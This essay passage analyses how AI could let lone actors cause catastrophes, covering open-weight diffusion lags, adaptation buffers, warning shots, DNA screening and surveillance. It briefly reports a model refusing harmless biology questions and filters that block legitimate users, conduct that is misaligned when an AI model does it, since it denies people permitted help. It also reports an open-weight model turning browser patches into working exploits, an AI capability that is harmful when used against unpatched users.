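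Some people could cause a catastrophe without meaning to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. Its example is a research team that publishes an AI system with biological skills in the hope of saving lives, even though someone else could use it to make a weapon. The least cautious team can expose everyone to that risk, even if other teams would hold back.

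When several groups can each act alone, the chance that at least one misjudges the risk grows with their number. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose that 20 laboratories make the same dangerous discovery, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent, even though all 20 mean well. An estimate that counts only people with murderous motives would leave out this danger.

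### Why possible attacks go untried

Amodei says the best objection to his own argument is that people who want to kill may not choose a biological attack, even if AI makes one possible. Such an attack could easily infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't resemble the military fantasies that many violent people have. It could also take months, which is more patience than most disturbed people have. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about hacking, where the harm depends on who finds a new capability appealing as well as on what it can do.

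The history of lone attacks supports this objection, since most killers don't seem to look for the method that would kill the most people. The arson attack in Daegu killed 192 people using a method almost anyone could have copied, but almost nobody has come close to that death toll. The American mass shooters killed an average of about seven people each. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* finds that most terrorist attacks with knives and similar weapons caused only one or two casualties, yet lone attackers in Western Europe and North America often chose these weapons between 2014 and 2020.

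Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the 11 September hijackers were. He expects somebody will eventually want to kill as many people as possible, and writes that this motive "only has to materialize once". He also fears that advances in biology could make it possible to attack people of a particular ancestry, which would give some ideologues a reason they now lack to use a disease.

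The claim that a motive need only arise once is too strong, because the person who has it must also succeed. If such a person appears once in ten years and has a 1 per cent chance of success, the expected wait for a catastrophe is about 1,000 years. The hijackers are also an imperfect example. They were patient, but they had an organisation behind them, and their method took hours to carry out once they had boarded.

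Amodei is more convincing when he says that motives can change. He notes that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings became more common later. He thinks killers were copying each other rather than responding to new technology. If he is right, the small number of people who would choose a biological attack today is a poor predictor of the number in ten years. One widely reported successful attack could make the method attractive to people who had never considered it.

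Fashion is therefore weak protection, but the time an attack takes is stronger protection. An attack that takes an afternoon needs only a brief impulse, and among hundreds of millions of people somebody will probably have one. Six months of careful work rules out most people in crisis and leaves a much smaller number of patient ideologues and experts. Premise 3 is very plausible for quick attacks and uncertain for slow ones, so the danger would rise sharply if AI turned months of work into days.

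## Fast or gradual spread: does society get time to react?

Even if AI did turn months of dangerous work into days, the harm would depend on how well everyone else had prepared by then. Premise 4 is that defences will not adjust in time. Arguments about it often go wrong because people confuse three speeds:

- how fast the best AI models improve
- how fast a given capability becomes cheap and widely available
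- how fast people, companies and governments adapt to it

The spread of a capability counts as fast if it becomes widely available before people can adapt to it, and gradual if they have time to adapt first. Six months is plenty of time to fix a web browser, for example, but far too little to replace the computers in every hospital.

### How fast a capability spreads

Open-weight models are the best guide to how soon a capability reaches everybody, since anyone can download them. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, tracks how far these models lag behind the best closed models, which companies run on their own computers. Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, make similar comparisons. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a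 model can do.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall capability | about 6 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Hacking | about 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
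| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The CAISI rows count back from June 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI found it about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as one from February 2026.

Estimates differ on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking or in general, but most fall between four and seven months. The true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates its score. This is harder to do with private questions, which may explain why the lag is longer on private benchmarks.

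The lag shows no clear trend either. AISI's estimate for hacking used to be 6 to 10 months and has since shrunk. Epoch's overall estimate grew slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

Prices are falling too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the cost of using AI to reach a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of about five to ten each year between April 2024 and November 2025. Some earlier estimates were as high as a thousandfold a year, partly because they used the price per token (a word or part of a word), and newer models use many more tokens to answer a question. On the science test, the price of the highest scores fell fastest, by a factor of 31 a year.

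Meanwhile, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Someone with little money therefore can't keep up with the best models, but can soon afford to do what those models could do a year earlier. If the cost of a given task kept falling five- to tenfold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost between $10 and $40 in two years.

Most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home, so they rent computing power from a company, which could in principle notice what they are doing. In its latest estimate, from August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the best models. After that, an attacker can use the capability without any company watching.

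### The adaptation buffer

These delays give defenders some time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains where that time comes from. In the paper's model, a developer who spends an amount *i* on computing power gets an AI system with performance *p* = *f*(*i*). As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the same amount buys more performance.

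Pilz and colleagues divide the result into an *access effect* and a *performance effect*. The access effect is that any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a model to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model for everyone, including the biggest companies.

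A dangerous capability will therefore usually appear first at a company that spends a great deal on training. Smaller companies can afford to reproduce it later, and eventually individuals can too. By then the biggest companies should have something stronger, which they can use for defence. But if someone releases or steals a model's parameters, others can get the capability before they could afford to train the model themselves.

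The *adaptation buffer* is the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. Pilz and colleagues call it a "critical period". The newer name comes from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, in which the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should use this time to strengthen defences instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce for ever. She compares AI to an imaginary world where building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could guard the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium.

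Toner argues that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight versions, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability before it arrives. She thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known disease agents, since OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. The Active Site trial later found at most a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025. Her estimate therefore looks a little early, which is useful if someone uses the extra time.

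The buffer is weaker for hacking. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began. If open-weight models followed four to seven months later, they reached that level between August and November. It could have taken them longer, because the average lag may not hold for an unusually large jump. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

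Some buffers are far shorter than this. When programmers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix can become public before users receive the update. Epoch found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could use such fixes to work out the original flaws and attack people who had not yet updated. It produced working attacks for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A browser company could respond by sending out updates sooner, but a hospital that runs old software on its scanners has no remedy that easy.

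### How faster AI research could shorten the buffer

AI already helps to write the software behind new AI models. If it made research much faster, defenders could have less time to deal with each new danger, even if open-weight models stayed six months behind the best models. If the best models improved twice as fast, for example, six months would bring as many new dangers as a year did before, while the officials and engineers who have to deal with them would still work at the same speed. Toner says she would not like our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil.

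Faster research could also make each capability cheap sooner. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, a task that costs $8,100 today would cost $100 in four years. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the same drop would take two years.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger of "adaptation lag", in which safety measures and government oversight fall behind the technology. At the time, the British and American institutes tested models only before public release and could not track models that companies used privately for research. A company could therefore be months ahead without the government knowing. Clymer and colleagues want companies to tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks.

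They also worry about theft. A stolen model can reach criminals or a hostile government at once, leaving society no time to prepare. If the model could improve itself, it could also become more dangerous after the theft. Clymer and colleagues call rapid self-improvement speculative, but they think most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, which is several times as long as open-weight models lag behind the leading closed models.

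Faster research could instead lengthen the buffer if a company kept its advances secret and open-weight developers fell further behind. Defenders would benefit only if the company shared what it knew or used its better models to help them. Its lead would also raise concerns about the power of whoever controls the company.

### The case for gradual change

Many researchers expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if the technology improves quickly. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight Institute in April 2025. They consider AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, so its effects could still be enormous. But they expect those effects to take decades, because a new method has to become a useful product, and people and organisations then have to change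 how they work.

In about 50 kinds of decision about people's lives, such as predicting who will commit a crime, most prediction software still relies on decades-old statistics. Safety is one reason newer methods spread slowly. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Even popular products can have a small effect at first. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

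The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious users. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot on their phones today. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT to help make clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. It concludes that the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads.

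Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the economy has held up reasonably well so far. When they returned to the subject in May 2026, US economic growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Their more recent position is also closer to their critics' than the word "normal" suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available. They still think people and organisations will set the pace of change in society.

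### One person does not need an organisation

In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". Criminals don't need a committee or regulator to approve the software they use. Narayanan and Kapoor instead base their case against panic about misuse on the *offence–defence balance*, which is how hard it is to cause a harm compared with preventing or containing it, and on society's ability to become more resilient.

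Slow adoption of AI by companies is little reassurance about lone attackers. The economy depends on what the average company does, but the danger from individuals depends on the fastest and most determined misusers. If 1 per cent of companies adopt a new AI tool in its first year, economists will struggle to see any effect, but the same adoption rate among 1,000 would-be attackers means that ten of them have it.

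Some of the reasons for slow adoption do apply to individuals, though. Driverless cars took a long time because developers had to test them in the real world, where mistakes can do serious harm. Someone working with dangerous microbes has the same problem, since a mistake could kill them or lead the police to them, but a hacker can usually try again after a failure. Slow progress in the physical world should therefore reassure us somewhat about biological attacks, but hardly at all about hacking.

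Slow organisations also make premise 4 more plausible, because defence depends on them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm that a given spread of an AI capability would cause. Much of that work falls to institutions such as hospitals, power companies and local governments. If they need ten years to adopt a useful AI tool, they may need about as long to adopt the defences against a harmful one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a critic who says that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

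Fast adoption doesn't solve this if safety measures come later. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming part of the core operations of American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A power company that adopts AI quickly may get better at spotting intruders, but it may also give them a new way in.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society has coped with this kind of problem before. Programs that find security flaws automatically have been far better than people at some of this work for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, and software became safer. But they admit that attackers briefly had a huge advantage on the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real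 risk this time, and they call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming.

The early internet shows that defences can catch up after attacks have begun. It is acceptable to learn from attacks that close shopping sites for a few hours, but it would be terrible to learn this way about a disease that kills millions.

### Will a small attack come first?

Scott Alexander, who had used a parable about home-made atomic bombs to warn against spreading AI too freely, made a more hopeful argument in 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he wrote that the public hates to prepare for disasters but loves to react to them, as it did after 11 September and Covid-19. He expects a *warning shot*, a limited disaster that prompts the public to respond before a much larger disaster happens.

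Alexander reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective. At twice the effectiveness, someone who would have killed one person with anthrax letters might kill two. Alexander thinks the government would then panic and ban the AI models that made this possible. He can't imagine the government doing nothing while terrorists wiped out whole towns every week.

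Alexander also concedes what he considers the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that AI could go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold without anyone attempting one in the meantime.

Going from a twofold to a thousandfold increase in effectiveness takes about nine doublings, because 2 × 2<sup>9</sup> = 1,024. If effectiveness doubles every six months, the window for a warning lasts four and a half years. If attempts happen at random, on average once every two years, the expected number in that window is 4.5 ÷ 2 = 2.25, and the chance of none is e<sup>−2.25</sup>, or about 11 per cent.

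If effectiveness doubles every three months, the window shrinks to two and a quarter years. At an average of one attempt every five years, the expected number of attempts in that window is 0.45, and the chance of none is about 64 per cent. The last column of the table also assumes that only one attempt in four gets enough attention to serve as a warning.

| Effectiveness doubles every | Length of window | Average time between attempts | Chance of no attempt | Chance of no warning if one attempt in four gets attention |
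|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 years | 2 years | 1% | 32% |
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 2 years | 11% | 57% |
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 5 years | 41% | 80% |
| 3 months | 2.25 years | 5 years | 64% | 89% |
| 3 months | 2.25 years | 20 months | 26% | 71% |

All the inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how quickly AI multiplies the effectiveness of a biological attack, and the Active Site trial's best estimate for laboratory tasks was less than one doubling. But the table shows how much Alexander's argument depends on the pace of AI progress and on whether people notice small attacks.

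Society might easily miss early warning signs. In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, the median death toll for attacks by non-state groups and individuals is zero, which Alexander finds reassuring. But a typical attacker could become twice as effective and still kill no one, so the change could go unnoticed. For an attack to serve as a warning, investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used AI, and the public would have to believe that it mattered.

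Alexander's first reply to the counterargument is that he expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, because more people will think they can succeed. In the last row of the table, attempts are three times as frequent as in the row above, which lowers the chance of no attempt from 64 to 26 per cent. This reply is reasonable, but it works only if the extra attackers appear early. If most of them wait until AI is hundreds of times more useful, their attacks will come too late to be a warning.

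He also thinks that hacking alone will be enough to get people's attention. To some extent, it already has. AISI reports that the jumps in hacking ability in April 2026 prompted international warnings. But the response has been much milder than a ban. The White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models, and The Next Web reports that it so far does not cover open-weight ones. Alexander could fairly answer that no hack has yet done enough damage to cause a panic.

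What governments do after a hacking disaster would also matter. A ban on powerful open-weight models would make biological attacks harder too, but better browser updates and safer hospital computers would not.

### When a warning would come too late

A small attack is a useful warning only if people can act on it before a larger one. Suppose a small attack happens when AI has made attackers twice as effective, and the government takes 18 months to respond. By then, attackers will be 16 times as effective as they were before AI if their effectiveness doubles every six months, or 128 times as effective if it doubles every three.

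A late ban could still help. People would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded, but Alexander points out that they could use them but not improve them the way a leading company could. The danger might therefore stop growing, or at least grow more slowly. However, Toner notes that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking.

Alexander's argument also assumes that harm grows smoothly, so that an attacker who can kill a thousand people must first have been able to kill two. This is roughly true of anthrax, but not of a contagious disease. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, but if the average is slightly above one, it can keep spreading until people change their behaviour or become immune. Making a disease slightly more contagious could therefore turn a failed attack into a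 disaster, with nothing in between to serve as a warning.

AI may also make attacks more likely to succeed rather than more deadly. Suppose a plot to release a contagious disease has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, and AI doubles this chance nine times, to about one in two. If attempts are equally common throughout, about half of the expected successes come after the ninth doubling. Before then, nearly all attempts fail, so any warning would have to come mostly from failed plots, which police and intelligence agencies may not find or may keep secret.

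Premise 4 is therefore already partly true for hacking. Attackers can get new tools within about half a year, while many schools, hospitals and small agencies need much longer to improve their defences. But society gets plenty of warnings about hacking, and most victims can recover. For biological attacks, the physical work required gives society more time to react, but the first clear warning could be the catastrophe itself. Governments that wait for a small attack before they prepare are relying on the first serious attacker using something like anthrax rather than a contagious disease.

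## What could stop the one person

Governments that prepare before the first serious attack have to decide which defense to rely on. They could let everyone have powerful AI, hoping that the many decent users will restrain the few dangerous ones. They could keep the most dangerous tools and materials away from people who might misuse them. Or they could watch the whole population closely enough to catch an attacker in the act.

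### Defence by the many

When Steven Levy raised the problem of "Dr. Evil" in 2015, Elon Musk said that OpenAI's founders had debated it quite a bit. Sam Altman replied that many AIs would restrain the few bad actors, just as "the collective force of humanity can contain the bad elements" (quoted in Slate Star Codex). Altman was more worried about a single AI vastly stronger than the rest, because nothing could counteract Dr. Evil if he got hold of it.

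Everyday experience supports Altman's view up to a point. A man who starts a fight on a bus will probably lose because the other passengers outnumber him. But their number matters only because he has to fight them, so it would make no difference if he had a bomb.

Scott Alexander's parable of the Model T bomb describes a weapon of this kind, which protects nobody even when every household can build one. In the parable, though, nobody can defend against the bomb or survive a mistake with it. People who favour openness deny that AI is like this, and a parable can't prove them wrong.

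Alexander also worried about carelessness. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries along the way, Dr. Amoral can download them, skip the testing and finish first, however careful everyone else is.

Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. Volkswagen had used trade secrecy to hide what its emissions software did, and Hibbard feared that AI companies would likewise manipulate the public in secret. He accepted that openness might help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral start a secret project. But he expected human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions had, so governments could detect and stop such a project. His argument applies better to building the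 strongest AI than to using a finished model, which can run unnoticed on a home computer.

Alexander has since softened his position. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he objected to OpenAI's original plan because he assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could run a leading laboratory. Progress turned out to depend on enormous computing power, and he now calls himself neutral about open-weight models. The need for computing power hinders Dr. Amoral, who wants to build something more powerful, but Dr. Evil may need only the model he already has.

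### The open letter of July 2026

The question became politically urgent in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, startled Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models. Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against premature restrictions. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the number of signatories soon grew to 235, including OpenAI.

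Most of the letter is about competition and cost, but its security section updates Altman's argument. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model after releasing its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models with comparable abilities to detect attacks and rehearse their responses. They also argue that closed models are not safe by default, because intruders can breach them and outsiders may be unable to see when they fail. If society relies on a handful of closed models, one failure could affect everyone.

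Dario Amodei did not sign. In a reply that Anthropic published three days later, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about terrorism or hacking, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

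A company whose closed model fails a mandatory test can add filters and limit who uses it, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. The test could therefore amount to a ban on some of the most capable open-weight models. Alexander points out that Amodei praises open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, while the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Amodei mentions promising research on making open-weight models safer, including work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio, and would use the tests to judge whether such methods are good enough.

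Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open ones. The argument that defenders need the same tools as attackers is much stronger for some kinds of attack than for others, so it is better to judge the two sides on each kind separately.

### When numbers help

Suppose 100 people each attempt an attack and defenders have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one. On average, one attack succeeds. That defence is good enough against data theft, because victims can change their passwords, restore their files and perhaps help the police find the thief. But it is inadequate against the release of a disease that could kill billions, where even one success could be catastrophic. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent.

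Wide access to AI gives better tools to both attackers and defenders. If it doubles the number of attempts from 100 to 200, defenders have to halve their failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent to keep the risk the same. More defenders can therefore make everyone safer only if they reduce the failure rate faster than attempts increase.

The idea that many defenders can stop one attacker is most plausible for software. One person who finds a flaw can help protect a billion computers, because a company can copy the repair almost for free. Many people can search for flaws at once, and not all of them need to be good at it. Having many defenders can also deter an attacker who has something to lose. An extortionist wants to be free to spend the money, so a high chance of arrest may deter him, but it won't deter someone who expects to die.

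Even so, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes a familiar imbalance in which defenders have to protect every part of a system and the attacker needs only one flaw they missed. Repairs also come too late if an attack has already shut down something people need to stay alive.

A contagious disease keeps spreading without further effort from the attacker. If infections double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. Meanwhile, scientists have to develop a vaccine, factories have to make it and nurses have to give it to people one at a time. Millions of citizens with excellent AI models could do little to speed this up. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* cites an August 2025 report in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND concluded that biology currently favours the attacker.

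The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, thinks that defence is "generally a losing game" because destroying things is easier and cheaper than protecting them. In his Cold War example, the Soviet Union was considering a missile defence system, and Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Soviets that America would simply build more missiles, which would cost less than a system that could destroy them.

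Huemer's rule has large exceptions. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which had killed people for many centuries. Investing in defence can also shift the offence–defence balance. *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) calls for AI that helps to detect and diagnose diseases, develop treatments and trace where a microbe came from. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 25 days sooner lets the response begin with 1/32 as many infections.

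Those improvements depend mainly on laboratories, hospitals and governments, and they don't require every household to have the most powerful AI. Altman's answer to Dr. Evil is therefore reasonable for most hacking but weak for a pandemic, because the response could come too late even if everyone else opposed the attacker.

### Limits on access

If a defence can't be relied on after an attack begins, the alternative is to keep the attacker from getting what they need. Four kinds of limit matter most, and they differ in whom they stop and whom they inconvenience.

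| Measure | Whom it mainly stops | Cost to legitimate users | US legal position in late 2026 | Does it work with downloaded models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, filters and account bans | People who need a lot of help from the model | Refusals of harmless questions | Left mainly to companies | Not reliably |
| Vetting users | Anonymous or unqualified people | Proof of identity and purpose; some honest people fail the check | Left mainly to companies | No |
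| Staged release | Everyone outside the first group, for a limited time | A delay before they can use the model | Voluntary federal testing of some closed models | Only until publication |
| Screening DNA orders | Buyers with no good reason to want a dangerous sequence | Checks, records and possible delays | New rules for federally funded buyers, in full force from October 2027 | Yes, if the attacker needs to buy DNA |

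Refusals and filters do society little harm when they block only dangerous requests, but a murderer, a nurse and a student revising for an exam may all want the same facts about a virus. Alexander jokes about how quickly Anthropic's Claude Fable "seizes up" when someone asks it a biology question, though he says the model has since become slightly more graceful. Making a filter stricter reduces the risk but leads to more refusals of harmless questions.

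Vetting users can reduce the amount of legitimate work that safeguards block. A company can give fuller answers to people who have proved who they are and why they need the information. This should keep out an anonymous loner, but it would probably have let in Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, because he had excellent credentials. It may also shut out a talented amateur or a researcher at an institution the company doesn't know.

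*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, considers Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. It lists regulated work, authorised security testing and the analysis of sensitive data among the legitimate uses for open models. A hospital, for instance, may have good reasons not to send patients' records to an outside company's computers.

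In a staged release, testers or defenders get a model before the public does, so they have a chance to find dangers and repair software before an attacker can use the same model. This lengthens the adaptation buffer without permanently denying the public the model, but it also delays useful new tools.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that officials then agreed on guidelines under which companies voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The guidelines exempt American open-weight models, although Xinhua reports that the exemption may end for models that later make a breakthrough.

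Companies may feel considerable pressure to take part in the review, even though it is voluntary. Ramkumar reports that executives thought it risky to skip the review, and that OpenAI delayed its latest models while officials finished the guidelines. But companies and officials could disagree about which models count as state of the art, and the White House doesn't plan to publish the details. The guidelines also focus on hacking, so a model with average hacking skills and unusual biological knowledge might not qualify for review.

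### Why downloaded models escape

Refusals, account bans and vetting depend on a company controlling access to the model, so they offer little protection once someone has downloaded it. Staged release can help only before the weights are public.

One country's rules also address only part of the problem. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority because most of the capable ones are Chinese. This would help businesses that want a trustworthy model, but it would do less to stop a determined attacker, who can choose the least safe model available.

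Governments could try to control models before publication instead. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work, but only at the right chokepoints. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether American law treats a model's weights as speech. If it does, requiring a licence to publish them could conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

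Amodei accepts that mandatory tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to agree to them. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because these weapons would endanger China too. Until there is such an agreement, countries have good reason to look for controls that don't depend on which model an attacker uses.

### Screening orders for DNA

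Screening DNA orders is one such control. Biologists often buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies instead of making it themselves. A company that screens its orders checks whether the requested DNA is linked to a dangerous microbe or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Someone who gets instructions from an AI model may still need to order the DNA, so screening can help even when nobody monitors the model.

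*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and showed that the technology could be dangerous as well as useful. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies could choose whether to use it. A voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for checks that careless competitors can skip.

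In June 2026, Altman and Amodei joined other executives and scientists in asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Their agreement is notable because they run rival companies and took different sides over the open-weights letter the following month. The request is also convenient for them, because the rules would mostly apply to another industry.

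The White House issued a stronger policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that a government agency has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the policy, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must normally refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised.

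A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. That gives universities a strong reason to comply, but it could also make them cautious about harmless work. In 2019, Bostrom had proposed going further by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone and not allowing people to buy their own machines for making it.

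The new American policy does not cover privately funded companies, laboratories or individuals. It doesn't require suppliers to screen every customer, though many probably will if they already have a screening system. A future president could also change the policy. Two bills before Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded research, but neither had become law by mid-November.

Senator Cotton's office lists several large DNA companies among the supporters of the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*. They have a commercial reason to support it, since a universal rule would stop competitors from saving money by skipping screening. But the bill describes screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader system. Screening can't stop someone who already has a dangerous microbe, and it depends on software recognising dangerous sequences. Researchers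 have already had to repair one weakness in that software that AI-designed sequences exposed.

Other countries need similar rules, because DNA is easy to send abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign suppliers have to screen their orders to sell in the large American market.

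### Bostrom's surveillance state

All these limits depend on an attacker needing something that others can withhold. Bostrom worries about a technology for which this isn't true, like his imaginary bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. He would then expect disaster unless civilisation leaves the semi-anarchic default condition of limited policing, limited global cooperation and varied motives. He considers four ways to stabilise such a world:

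- restrict technological development
- change people's motives, so that no large population with the usual human variety remains
- make preventive policing extremely effective
- create effective global governance

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls *differential technological development*. For example, vaccines should come before the diseases that somebody might engineer. This can delay the danger, but it doesn't help for long if no defence is possible. Changing people's motives is no more promising, since one remaining attacker could be enough to cause disaster.

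That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme policing might involve. The name comes from a prison design that lets guards watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station". The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take off the tag only in places that have enough other sensors.

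Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover everyone on Earth for less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. He thinks it might save money by preventing ordinary crime. It would need global governance, because someone could prepare a pandemic in any country that refused to watch its citizens.

The sinister names in this scenario make it read like satire, and Bostrom does not say that governments should build it. He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. It would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, but he argues that the possibility of an easy, devastating weapon should be given some weight in that decision.

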